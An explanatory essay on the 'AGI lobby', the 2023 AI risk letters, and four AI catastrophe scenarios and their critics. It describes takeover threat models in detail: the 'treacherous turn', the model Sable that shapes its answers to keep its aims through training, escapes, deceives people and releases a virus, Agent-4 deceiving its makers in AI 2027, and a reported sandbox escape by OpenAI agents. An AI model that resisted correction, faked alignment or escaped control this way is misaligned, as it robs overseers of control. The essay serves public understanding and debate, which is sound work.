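# Doomsday scenarios for artificial general intelligence and the lobby for building it

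## What is the "AGI lobby", and where does the name come from?

The "AGI lobby" is a name for the people and organisations who want companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and who think its dangers are manageable. The name comes from a critic, Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics. It appears in his essay *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, which the New York Times published on 30 June 2023. After a comic example of robot vacuum cleaners growing too powerful for their owners, Morozov wrote that discussions of AGI were full of "such apocalyptic scenarios", yet "a nascent A.G.I. lobby of academics, investors and entrepreneurs" answered that a safe version of the technology would be a boon to civilisation.

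Morozov wrote that this lobby believes AGI is inevitable, that a safe form of it would benefit everybody, and that nobody has a better idea for fixing humanity's problems or extending its intelligence. People who believe all this, he wrote, find it immoral to leave the technology alone. He calls this set of beliefs "A.G.I.-ism" and thinks it is mistaken.

Morozov called Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, "the face of this campaign". Altman had begun a world tour to charm lawmakers. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Morozov quotes, Altman wrote that AGI could bring abundance, a faster-growing world economy and new scientific knowledge. The year before, he had called AGI "probably necessary for humanity to survive".

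Morozov contrasts the lobby with the catastrophe scenarios, but Altman doesn't fit this contrast as neatly as the essay suggests, because he held both positions at once. He wrote in the same text that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do grievous harm to the world, and that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". But he argued that the benefits were so large that stopping the work permanently was neither possible nor desirable, so society and the developers had to "figure out how to get it right".

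### The two letters of 2023

Morozov wrote his essay seven months after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became widely available on 30 November 2022. The essay opens with two public appeals from the spring of 2023. When he returned to the subject in *The AI We Deserve* (2024), by Morozov, Eno and colleagues, he still found ChatGPT's release date hard to believe.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology, issued the earlier letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The demand was narrower than many later accounts suggest. The signers said they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and they closed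 by looking forward to a long "AI summer" of benefits. They also quoted Altman's statement in OpenAI's planning text that at some point it might be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The institute's staff drafted the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI, alongside Bengio, Russell and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. The letter leaked before its embargo ended, and the institute admitted that some early signatures were false because people had maliciously added other people's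 names. The count on its site later passed 31,000.

The second appeal was a single sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. It declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to show them how many others shared them. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the heads of three leading laboratories at the top of the list of signers: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons, but Meta's leaders did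 not. Morozov counted more than 350 signers in all.

Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both texts, but only the March letter contained a demand, which would have delayed the work of a handful of companies by half a year. The "global priority" in the May statement could mean a ban, a licensing scheme or a larger research budget. That is probably why people who were building the technology could sign it alongside people who wanted them to stop. A signature on the May statement therefore shows that someone took the risk of extinction seriously, but very little about what they wanted done.

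### The terms, and the missing test

Together, the two appeals cover what writers in this field call existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The May statement names extinction, while the March letter asks whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", which people could in principle survive.

Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. People who want a halt increasingly want it to apply to superintelligence. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 134,000 people have signed. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

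Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Definitions differ on whose wishes count. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions for the American broadcaster NPR, ties the word to human values and safety rules, whereas ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* describes it as obedience to the programmer's intentions. The difference matters for Morozov's phrase "once made safe", because a system could obey its programmers perfectly and still serve them at everyone else's expense.

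AGI is the least settled of these terms. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead define it as a system that at least matches a "well-educated adult" in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They divided a standard psychological model of human abilities into ten areas, such as reasoning, reading and writing, and long-term memory, and adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. Each area is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and OpenAI's 2025 model, GPT-5, scored 57. The researchers state that the score does not measure economically valuable know-how or directly predict automation.

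So the two definitions can classify the same machine differently. A system that did most office jobs better than people but could not store new long-term memories might well qualify under the Charter, but it could not score above 90 on the Hendrycks scale. The scoring is also disputed. GPT-5 got zero for long-term memory storage but lost only ten points, because Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores for each area. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that such a sum lets excellence in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another.

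In September 2026, the lack of a test for AGI led to a public dispute over whether it had arrived. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman suggested that people might one day date AGI from "about this model", as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Astra met perhaps one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared the model with the Charter. Astra scored 59.3% on one set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on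 a test of automating whole workflows, but the Charter sets no pass mark, so neither score settles whether Astra is AGI. Brockman and Huang also have products to sell, which is a reason to treat their claims with caution but does not refute them.

This means two people can argue about whether to build AGI while picturing different machines. The March letter avoided this problem by naming an existing model as its threshold, and the institute suggested measuring the computation used in a training run.

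### Two senses of "lobby"

"Lobby" is also ambiguous. In the legal sense, lobbying is a paid activity that leaves records. Under the United States Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, people paid by a client or employer to contact federal officials must, above certain thresholds, register and regularly report the issues and the money involved. Testimony before a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact under the Act, and neither does a speech, article or open letter addressed to the public.

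Morozov uses "lobby" loosely, to mean a body of opinion that seeks influence. He describes an outlook that academics, investors and company founders share, and one prominent man's efforts to win over politicians, but he names no registered lobbyist or bill. A register of lobbyists would therefore show only part of what he meant, and his "lobby" would include a professor who sincerely holds the outlook and takes no money for it.

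### A map of the debate

Two questions sort most of the people involved. Is a catastrophe from AGI a serious possibility? And should anyone build AGI?

| Group | Is catastrophe a serious possibility? | Should anyone build AGI? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop advocates | Yes | No, at least until there is proof of safety | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark |
| Safety-minded builders | Yes | Yes, once or as they make it safe | Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis |
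| Accelerationists | Unlikely | Yes, and fast | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Jensen Huang |
| Present-harm critics | Doubtful, and a distraction | It is the wrong goal | Timnit Gebru, Evgeny Morozov |

Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, heads the Future of Life Institute. Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 as a company that would put safety first. Hassabis describes himself as cautiously optimistic and wants "smart regulation". On the accelerationist side, Andreessen, a venture capitalist, listed "existential risk" as an enemy of progress in a 2023 manifesto, and Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, dismisses calls for more safety as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when she left in a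 dispute over a paper about the faults of large language models. Morozov's position is close to hers, though he says AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat" and objects to the project either way.

The AGI lobby is the two groups in the middle rows of this map. Both want to build AGI, but they disagree about the danger. Morozov was writing about both, since he quotes Andreessen as well as Altman, although his phrase "once made safe" describes only the builders who worry about the danger.

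Two press guides from September 2026 sort people largely by how much they fear AI. AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) has three camps: doomers, accelerationists, and a cautious middle of large companies. It puts Amodei among the doomers, with Yudkowsky. McQue has six groups and also puts the two men together, as effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good and now worries a great deal about AI. But Amodei runs one of the companies that Yudkowsky argues should be shut down, so understanding what each man is asking a government to do also requires knowing where he stands on building AGI. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard combined the same two positions in its debate *AI Triad*, which it divided among accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics.

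The guides also show that the four groups don't cover everyone. AFP leaves out the present-harm critics, but McQue gives them a section and adds a populist right around Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. Its members worry more about jobs, children and religious values than about extinction, but Bannon still wants AI development to slow down. He shares many of the present-harm critics' concerns, though his remedy is closer to that of the stop advocates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also hard to place. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects both utopian and dystopian visions and compares AI to electricity and the internet. They would presumably consider both of the map's questions badly framed.

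Musk is the hardest to place on the map. He signed the pause letter and has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at roughly 10 to 20 percent. But he also founded an AI company, xAI, and spent heavily to elect Donald Trump, who opposes limits on the technology. In September 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace of development, Musk posted that "Dario is right". People's places on the map can change over time. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* lists Musk under "shifted", along with Altman, whose alarm of 2023 had softened by 2025 and returned after OpenAI's own systems broke into another company.

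Many of those covered by Morozov's label reject it. OpenAI claims in its Charter to have a mission and a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. Accelerationists go further and make a similar charge against their opponents. According to AFP, they see the other side as a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accuse it of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

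## How do the catastrophe scenarios run, step by step?

Four scenarios have done most to shape the argument about AI catastrophe: a sudden takeover by a machine that improves itself, the story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, the forecast *AI 2027*, and a slow loss of human influence in which no machine rebels. All four assume that AI will become better than people at most of the things that give people power. They differ in how fast this happens and in which step the rest depends on, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

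### Sudden takeover

The oldest scenario comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

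The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Good's remark into a theory in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R (Bostrom's "recalcitrance") is how hard the next gain is to get. Once the system does most of its own design work, O grows along with I, and the outcome depends on R. Suppose the first doubling of I takes a year. If R stays constant, every later doubling also takes a year, and after ten years the system is about a thousand times as intelligent. If R rises in proportion to I, the growth in O and R cancels out, and after ten years the system has reached only eleven times its starting level. If R falls in inverse proportion to I, the second doubling takes six months, the third takes three months, and I grows without limit as the two-year mark approaches.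 People call this last case an explosion, though no physical machine could follow the curve to its end. Nobody knows which curve is closest to the truth, and I has no agreed unit.

Bostrom's best-known example of a dangerous AI is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It ends up turning everything within reach, including people, into paper clips or machinery for making them. As Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, people who fear AI use the example to show that a machine could kill everyone without malice.

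Two of Bostrom's claims support the example. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine wouldn't become kind or wise about its purposes just by becoming clever. Instrumental convergence holds that the same means are useful for very different goals. A system can better pursue almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal, and has more money, materials and computing power. If somebody switches the machine off, it makes no more paper clips, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it has nothing like a fear of death.

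In the full sequence, a company builds a system that does AI research better than its own staff, and the system improves itself faster than they can follow. While it is still weak, it behaves well because its makers would correct it if it misbehaved. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, its behaviour changes, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". People die because they are in the way or because the system has a use for the matter they are made of.

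This scenario depends mostly on how fast the system improves, because a single system gets a decisive lead only if it pulls ahead quickly. If the improvement took decades, people would see weaker systems try similar things and fail, and they would probably have several systems of comparable strength to set against one another.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker has criticised this kind of scenario since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates reward zingers and do little to establish the truth. The letter sets out four arguments instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter.

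Pinker begins by arguing that doomsday writers treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He reminded Pinker of their 2022 argument about language models that could not add one trophy to two. Alexander had expected larger models to get past such failures, while Pinker had doubted it. GPT-4 later did the sum easily. Alexander also cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' test scores, similar to the general factor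 found in human IQ tests. He accepts that AI systems are uneven, but expects that if they keep improving, they will overtake people even at the things they do relatively badly. He compares this to judging size. It can be hard to say whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than either.

Alexander has the stronger argument about whether machines can surpass people. His evidence is less relevant to Good's explosion, because a common factor in the scores of existing models doesn't measure how hard the next improvement will be. Pinker's point about experiments is directly relevant to that difficulty. If a system has to run slow experiments to learn anything new, R may rise quickly, and a machine much cleverer than people could still improve at a pace people can follow.

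According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker also wrote that the paper-clip story confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate and assumes a system that pursues one goal and ignores everything else. He had earlier mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers discussing that phrase under the Alignment Forum post *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* answered that he had missed instrumental convergence, which does not require such a lust.

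Pinker accepts part of Bostrom's case. He wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that being smart and wanting something are different things, which is close to the orthogonality thesis, but he doubts that anyone would build a system that pursues a goal without limit. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in a large class of simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to avoid shutdown and keep options open. This gives Bostrom only limited support, because the theorem covers perfect planners and counts across all possible goals, whereas companies train imperfect planners and choose what to reward with some care.

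Pinker puts his trust in safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and thinks tales of doom do nothing to prevent them. But he admits that he underestimated language models and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. Their recklessness weakens his case, because safety engineering protects people only if the companies take the time to do it.

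### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares depends less on speed. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Singal notes that their 2025 book became a bestseller.

The scenarios start with how companies make AI. Engineers write the training procedure but not the billions of numbers it produces, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will aim for. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can lead to the same good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. A taste for sweet food helped our ancestors survive and pass on their genes. Much later, humans invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only the selection pressure could hardly have predicted this invention.

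A superintelligence with such unexpected aims would have no particular reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win any conflict with humans, though they do not claim to know how. Similarly, someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human champion, can predict that they will lose but not which moves Stockfish will make.

The middle of the book illustrates one version of the conflict with a story. A company called Galvanic builds a model named Sable, which reasons in a form that people cannot read. During a long run on hard mathematics problems, Sable works out that further training would change its aims, and it shapes its answers so that the training leaves those aims unchanged. A copy then escapes from the company's computers, steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power, and gets people to work for it by paying or deceiving them. Later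 it arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer on a huge scale. Only AI can design treatments fast enough, so governments and companies give it more computers and build robots to replace lost workers. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and its use of the planet kills them all.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people get only one try, and very little on the virus or the cryptocurrency. Engineers can test their methods on systems too weak to kill anybody, but the methods have to work on the first system that could, and that system will differ from every one they tested. Engineers in most fields learn from disasters, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would be left to learn from this one, so they want governments to stop the work everywhere.

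In his review of the book, William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, disputed the comparison with evolution and the claim that there is only one try. He argues that developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, test a model in thousands of artificial situations, look inside it and train it again. He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from the claim that an AI's aims would be imperfect to the claim that they would be murderous. If capability grows in small steps, he argues, older systems can help check newer ones that differ only a little from them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system clever enough to be dangerous may also recognise a test, and that however small the steps are, one of them produces the first system that could take over.

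It's hard to know who is right, because the dispute is over how well present methods will work on systems that do not exist yet. The methods do fail on present systems. Singal describes how, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and how OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told them. But people found out, nobody died, and OpenAI could respond, which is how MacAskill expects failures to go.

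### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks stories like Sable's go wrong much earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), he calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology, and he traces the fear of it to three fallacies. The first is generality, the belief that a machine can have an all-purpose intelligence with no fixed bounds. The second is anthropomorphism, here meaning crediting a machine with its own goals and a wish to survive. The third is omnipotence, the assumption that superior calculation would bring unlimited power over the physical world.

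The charge of anthropomorphism has the best-developed reply. Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to stay switched on that doesn't depend on human psychology, so Mueller would need to show that machines will not pursue goals over long periods. On generality, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a mind that beats people at research, persuasion and strategy, not an unbounded one.

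The objection that the scenario treats the AI as omnipotent is harder to answer. Sable never needs unlimited power, since it works through money and hired people, as a human criminal would. But its plan still depends on laboratories, banks, supply chains and factories, and somebody could notice it at any of them. The argument that a much cleverer opponent would find a way around every obstacle, as Stockfish does, assumes that the world can be calculated like a chess game, in which both players see the whole position and no move depends on a shipment arriving.

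Mueller also objects to who makes these forecasts. He told Georgia Tech that computer scientists are "overwhelmed by" AI's success and are not good at putting it in its social and historical context. He added that in four decades of studying information technology policy he had never before seen anyone hail a technology as a harbinger of doom. That's a fair reason to ask for better evidence, though the warnings could also be new because this technology is different from earlier ones.

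### "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Alexander and three other forecasters. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, *AI 2027* gives dates and quantities, which make it much easier to check.

A fictional American company called OpenBrain sets out to automate its own research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 helps the company improve its algorithms about 50 percent faster than it could without AI. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the successor, Agent-2, and China's leading laboratory ends up only a few months behind. In March 2027 OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which writes code better than the best human engineers, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September Agent-4 is better at research than any human, and the company makes roughly a year of algorithmic progress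 each week. Its staff can no longer follow the work in detail. Then they find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

A committee of company executives and government officials must now decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee fears losing to China and keeps using it. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins everybody's trust and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and they design a joint successor, Consensus-1. Life is wonderful for a while. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a second and much longer reply to Alexander, highlights the cures for most diseases, the end of poverty and a Dow Jones index that has just passed one million. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and its drones hunt down the few survivors.

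In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and replaces it with models whose reasoning people can read. These models stay loyal, the United States keeps its lead and makes a deal with China, and humanity survives. But a small committee controls the most powerful technology in history. AI 2027 does not recommend this as a plan.

Everything after 2026 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why a large speedup is hard to achieve. If AI does half of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes only twice as fast. For research to go 50 times as fast, AI has to take over at least 98 percent of the work, including slow parts such as waiting for experiments to finish. Kokotajlo and his co-authors reply that better researchers also choose better experiments and so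 get more from the same computers. That is plausible, but nobody can say in advance whether the gain would be twofold or twentyfold.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. Most of the descriptive predictions had held up fairly well, but the measurable quantities had advanced at only about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The story has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, it would arrive after about 49 months, in the spring of 2029. The grades barely test the most important part of the forecast, that AI will greatly speed up research, because the story has only a modest speedup in 2025.

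Pinker noted in November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away. He also reported the authors' caveat that 2027 was their modal year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The mode is the year they thought most likely. The median is the year by which they thought the chances were even, and it comes later than the mode if the forecast has a long tail of late dates. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be evidence against their forecast but would not refute it.

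### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge *AI 2027* on its weakest point, the speed at which it expects AI to transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and the long process in which firms and governments change how they work. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for the same reasons, above all in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

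Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a machine's capability from its power, since people decide whether to let it do what it can do. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising and controlling AI.

The forecasters reply that their scenario needs very little diffusion at first. OpenBrain uses its models on its own research, so it doesn't need hospitals or courts to adopt them, and it reaches superintelligence before the rest of the economy changes. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that research has bottlenecks too, and that models become useful in the world largely by being used there. The two groups disagree mainly about how far a company can get by using its models only internally.

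The two groups narrowed their disagreement in a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in late 2025. Both accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. Both also thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt the dates and the speed of economic change in *AI 2027*, but a weaker reason to dismiss the dangers inside a laboratory.

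### Gradual disempowerment

The last scenario happens slowly, so slow diffusion is no objection to it. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, no system escapes or plots, and every AI may do just what its owner asks.

Kulveit and his colleagues begin with why large institutions serve people. People influence them explicitly by voting, suing, owning shares and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because institutions cannot run without them. Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. The scenario assumes that AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.

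Each step looks reasonable to whoever takes it. A company replaces staff because its competitors have done so. Wages shrink as a share of income, so the economy produces less for ordinary households and more for the owners of machines and for other companies. The state collects most of its revenue from AI firms and has less reason to care what its citizens think, much as some oil states can neglect people they don't need to tax. Automating the police and army removes a check on rulers, who no longer rely on people who might side with protesters. People get more of their news, entertainment and company from AI, which affects what they want and whom they trust. These changes reinforce one another, since economic power buys political influence, which is used to remove the laws that slowed the replacement. At the end people still exist, perhaps in comfort for a time, but they cannot change course,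 and institutions no longer have to keep them fed.

The scenario depends most on the failure of people's explicit levers of control. The best objection is that people would still own the companies and have votes, and could use both to tax AI firms, share out the income and reserve certain decisions for humans. With honest AI advisers, they might even defend their interests better than voters do today. There is some historical support for this objection, since pensioners do no paid work but are a powerful bloc in many democracies.

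Kulveit and his colleagues would answer that votes and property rights work because people uphold them. Pensioners can rely on theirs because they live among workers, officials and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves. Competition makes matters worse, because a country that keeps people in jobs a machine could do better may fall behind one that doesn't. The objection still has some force against the later stages, since a slow process gives people years to notice what is happening and act while they still can. How well they would use those years is a political question, closer to Mueller's subject than to computer science.

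The scenario also depends on AI replacing nearly all workers. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, or if some essential jobs still need humans, people keep their bargaining power.

### What a chain of likely steps adds up to

Pinker complains more generally that people who worry about AI start from a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). The whole chain may be unlikely even if each assumption sounds likely.

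The sudden takeover scenario can be divided into five steps: companies build a machine that outdoes people at AI research, it improves quickly, its aims conflict with human survival, it seeks power, and it succeeds. If the steps are independent and each has an 80 percent chance, the probability of all five is about 33 percent. At 90 percent per step the total would be 59 percent, and at 50 percent only 3, so small changes in confidence about each step greatly change the total.

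But the steps are probably not independent. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to be a hard problem, in which case each step has a 95 percent chance, or an easier one, in which case each has a 65 percent chance. Each step still has an 80 percent chance on average, but the probability of all five rises to about 44 percent. If the steps were so closely linked that they all happened or none did, it would be 80 percent. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply those figures. Yudkowsky accuses critics of the "multiple-stage fallacy", his name for splitting an event into many stages, giving each a modest probability without imagining that the earlier ones have come true, and arriving at a very small number.

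In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out six steps leading to a catastrophe by 2070. He gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, which shows how uncertain such figures are even with a sound method.

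A single chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. If two independent routes each had a 33 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 55 percent. Four independent routes at 10 percent each would give about 34 percent. But the four scenarios here are not independent, because all of them need AI that outperforms people at most important work. If the chance of developing such AI were 50 percent, adding more routes could never raise the total above 50 percent.

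Soares applies the same arithmetic to survival instead. He thinks catastrophe is the default and survival requires a chain of successes: somebody has to solve alignment, in time, with a method that the leading companies adopt. If survival required five such successes at 80 percent each, the chance of survival would be 33 percent and the chance of disaster 67 percent. Multiplying the probabilities can't show which outcome is the default. That depends on the earlier disputes over whether training produces the aims that developers intend and whether developers get more than one try.

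Most people who give a probability of doom, or "p(doom)", do not derive it from a chain of steps. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) quotes the phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the dispute. Robbins also points out that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that neither wants to ban it. Alexander also wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development.

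## Why are the scenarios called apocalyptic, and how are they put to the public?

In everyday English an apocalypse is an enormous disaster. Scholars of religion use the word more narrowly, for a kind of story that Jewish and Christian writers told in works such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In these stories, the present world is corrupt and good people suffer in it, but very soon it will end abruptly and a transformed world will follow. A few people know this in advance because God or an angel has shown them. The word covers this revelation as well as the disaster, since the Greek *apokalypsis* means an unveiling.

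### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, applied this idea to writing about robots and computers. In his paper *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he named three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, a desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books. For his 2010 book of the same name, he also interviewed roboticists and AI researchers.

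The writers Geraci studied were hopeful. The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In Geraci's reading (*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, 2010), the body takes the place of evil in their work, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death.

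Moravec and Kurzweil expect rescue to come from evolution, which they extend from living things to technology. They argue that computing power grows exponentially, so machine intelligence will at some point very rapidly pass human intelligence, a moment they call the singularity. At about the same time, they say, people will learn to copy their minds into machines, or "upload" them. Uploaded minds will be able to copy themselves and so need never die. They will simulate the dead closely enough to bring them back, and will turn the universe into an enormous thinking computer. Moravec and Kurzweil present all this as inevitable.

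Almost none of these writers believes in the God of the Bible, though Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest". Geraci claims that they took over the structure of the old apocalyptic story and some of its authority. He offers Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, sacred power can dwell in objects that people make, and Shinto priests often performed rituals for the first industrial robots in Japanese factories. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. None of these beliefs requires the present world to end. The examples suggest that the apocalyptic story comes from a particular religious inheritance and is not simply how people respond to clever machines, though a handful of examples can't show what most Japanese engineers think.

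The hopeful story had a mass audience well before the warnings did. *Rolling Stone* profiled Kurzweil in 2009, and a film about him sold out at the Tribeca festival in New York that year. Novelists such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow wrote about uploading and the singularity going wrong, but Geraci thinks their work still helped make the ideas familiar.

### One form for doom and paradise

People who warn of doom tell a story with much the same parts and a different ending.

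| Part of the story | Ancient Jewish and Christian texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Warnings of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly and die | Companies race to build what they cannot control |
| The break | God defeats evil | The singularity | An intelligence explosion |
| What follows | God's kingdom and angelic bodies | Immortal minds in a thinking universe | A world that machines run, without people |
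| Who sees it coming | Visionaries | Futurists with growth charts | Researchers, often with the same charts |

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, points out in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that *AI 2027* has two endings, one hopeful and one catastrophic. He also finds the hopeful version in what the builders of AGI say. Hassabis expects AGI to bring "a kind of golden era" in which people cure terrible diseases and colonise the galaxy, and Altman has written that "the takeoff has started". Bostrom also uses "takeoff", for the stage at which people may lose control.

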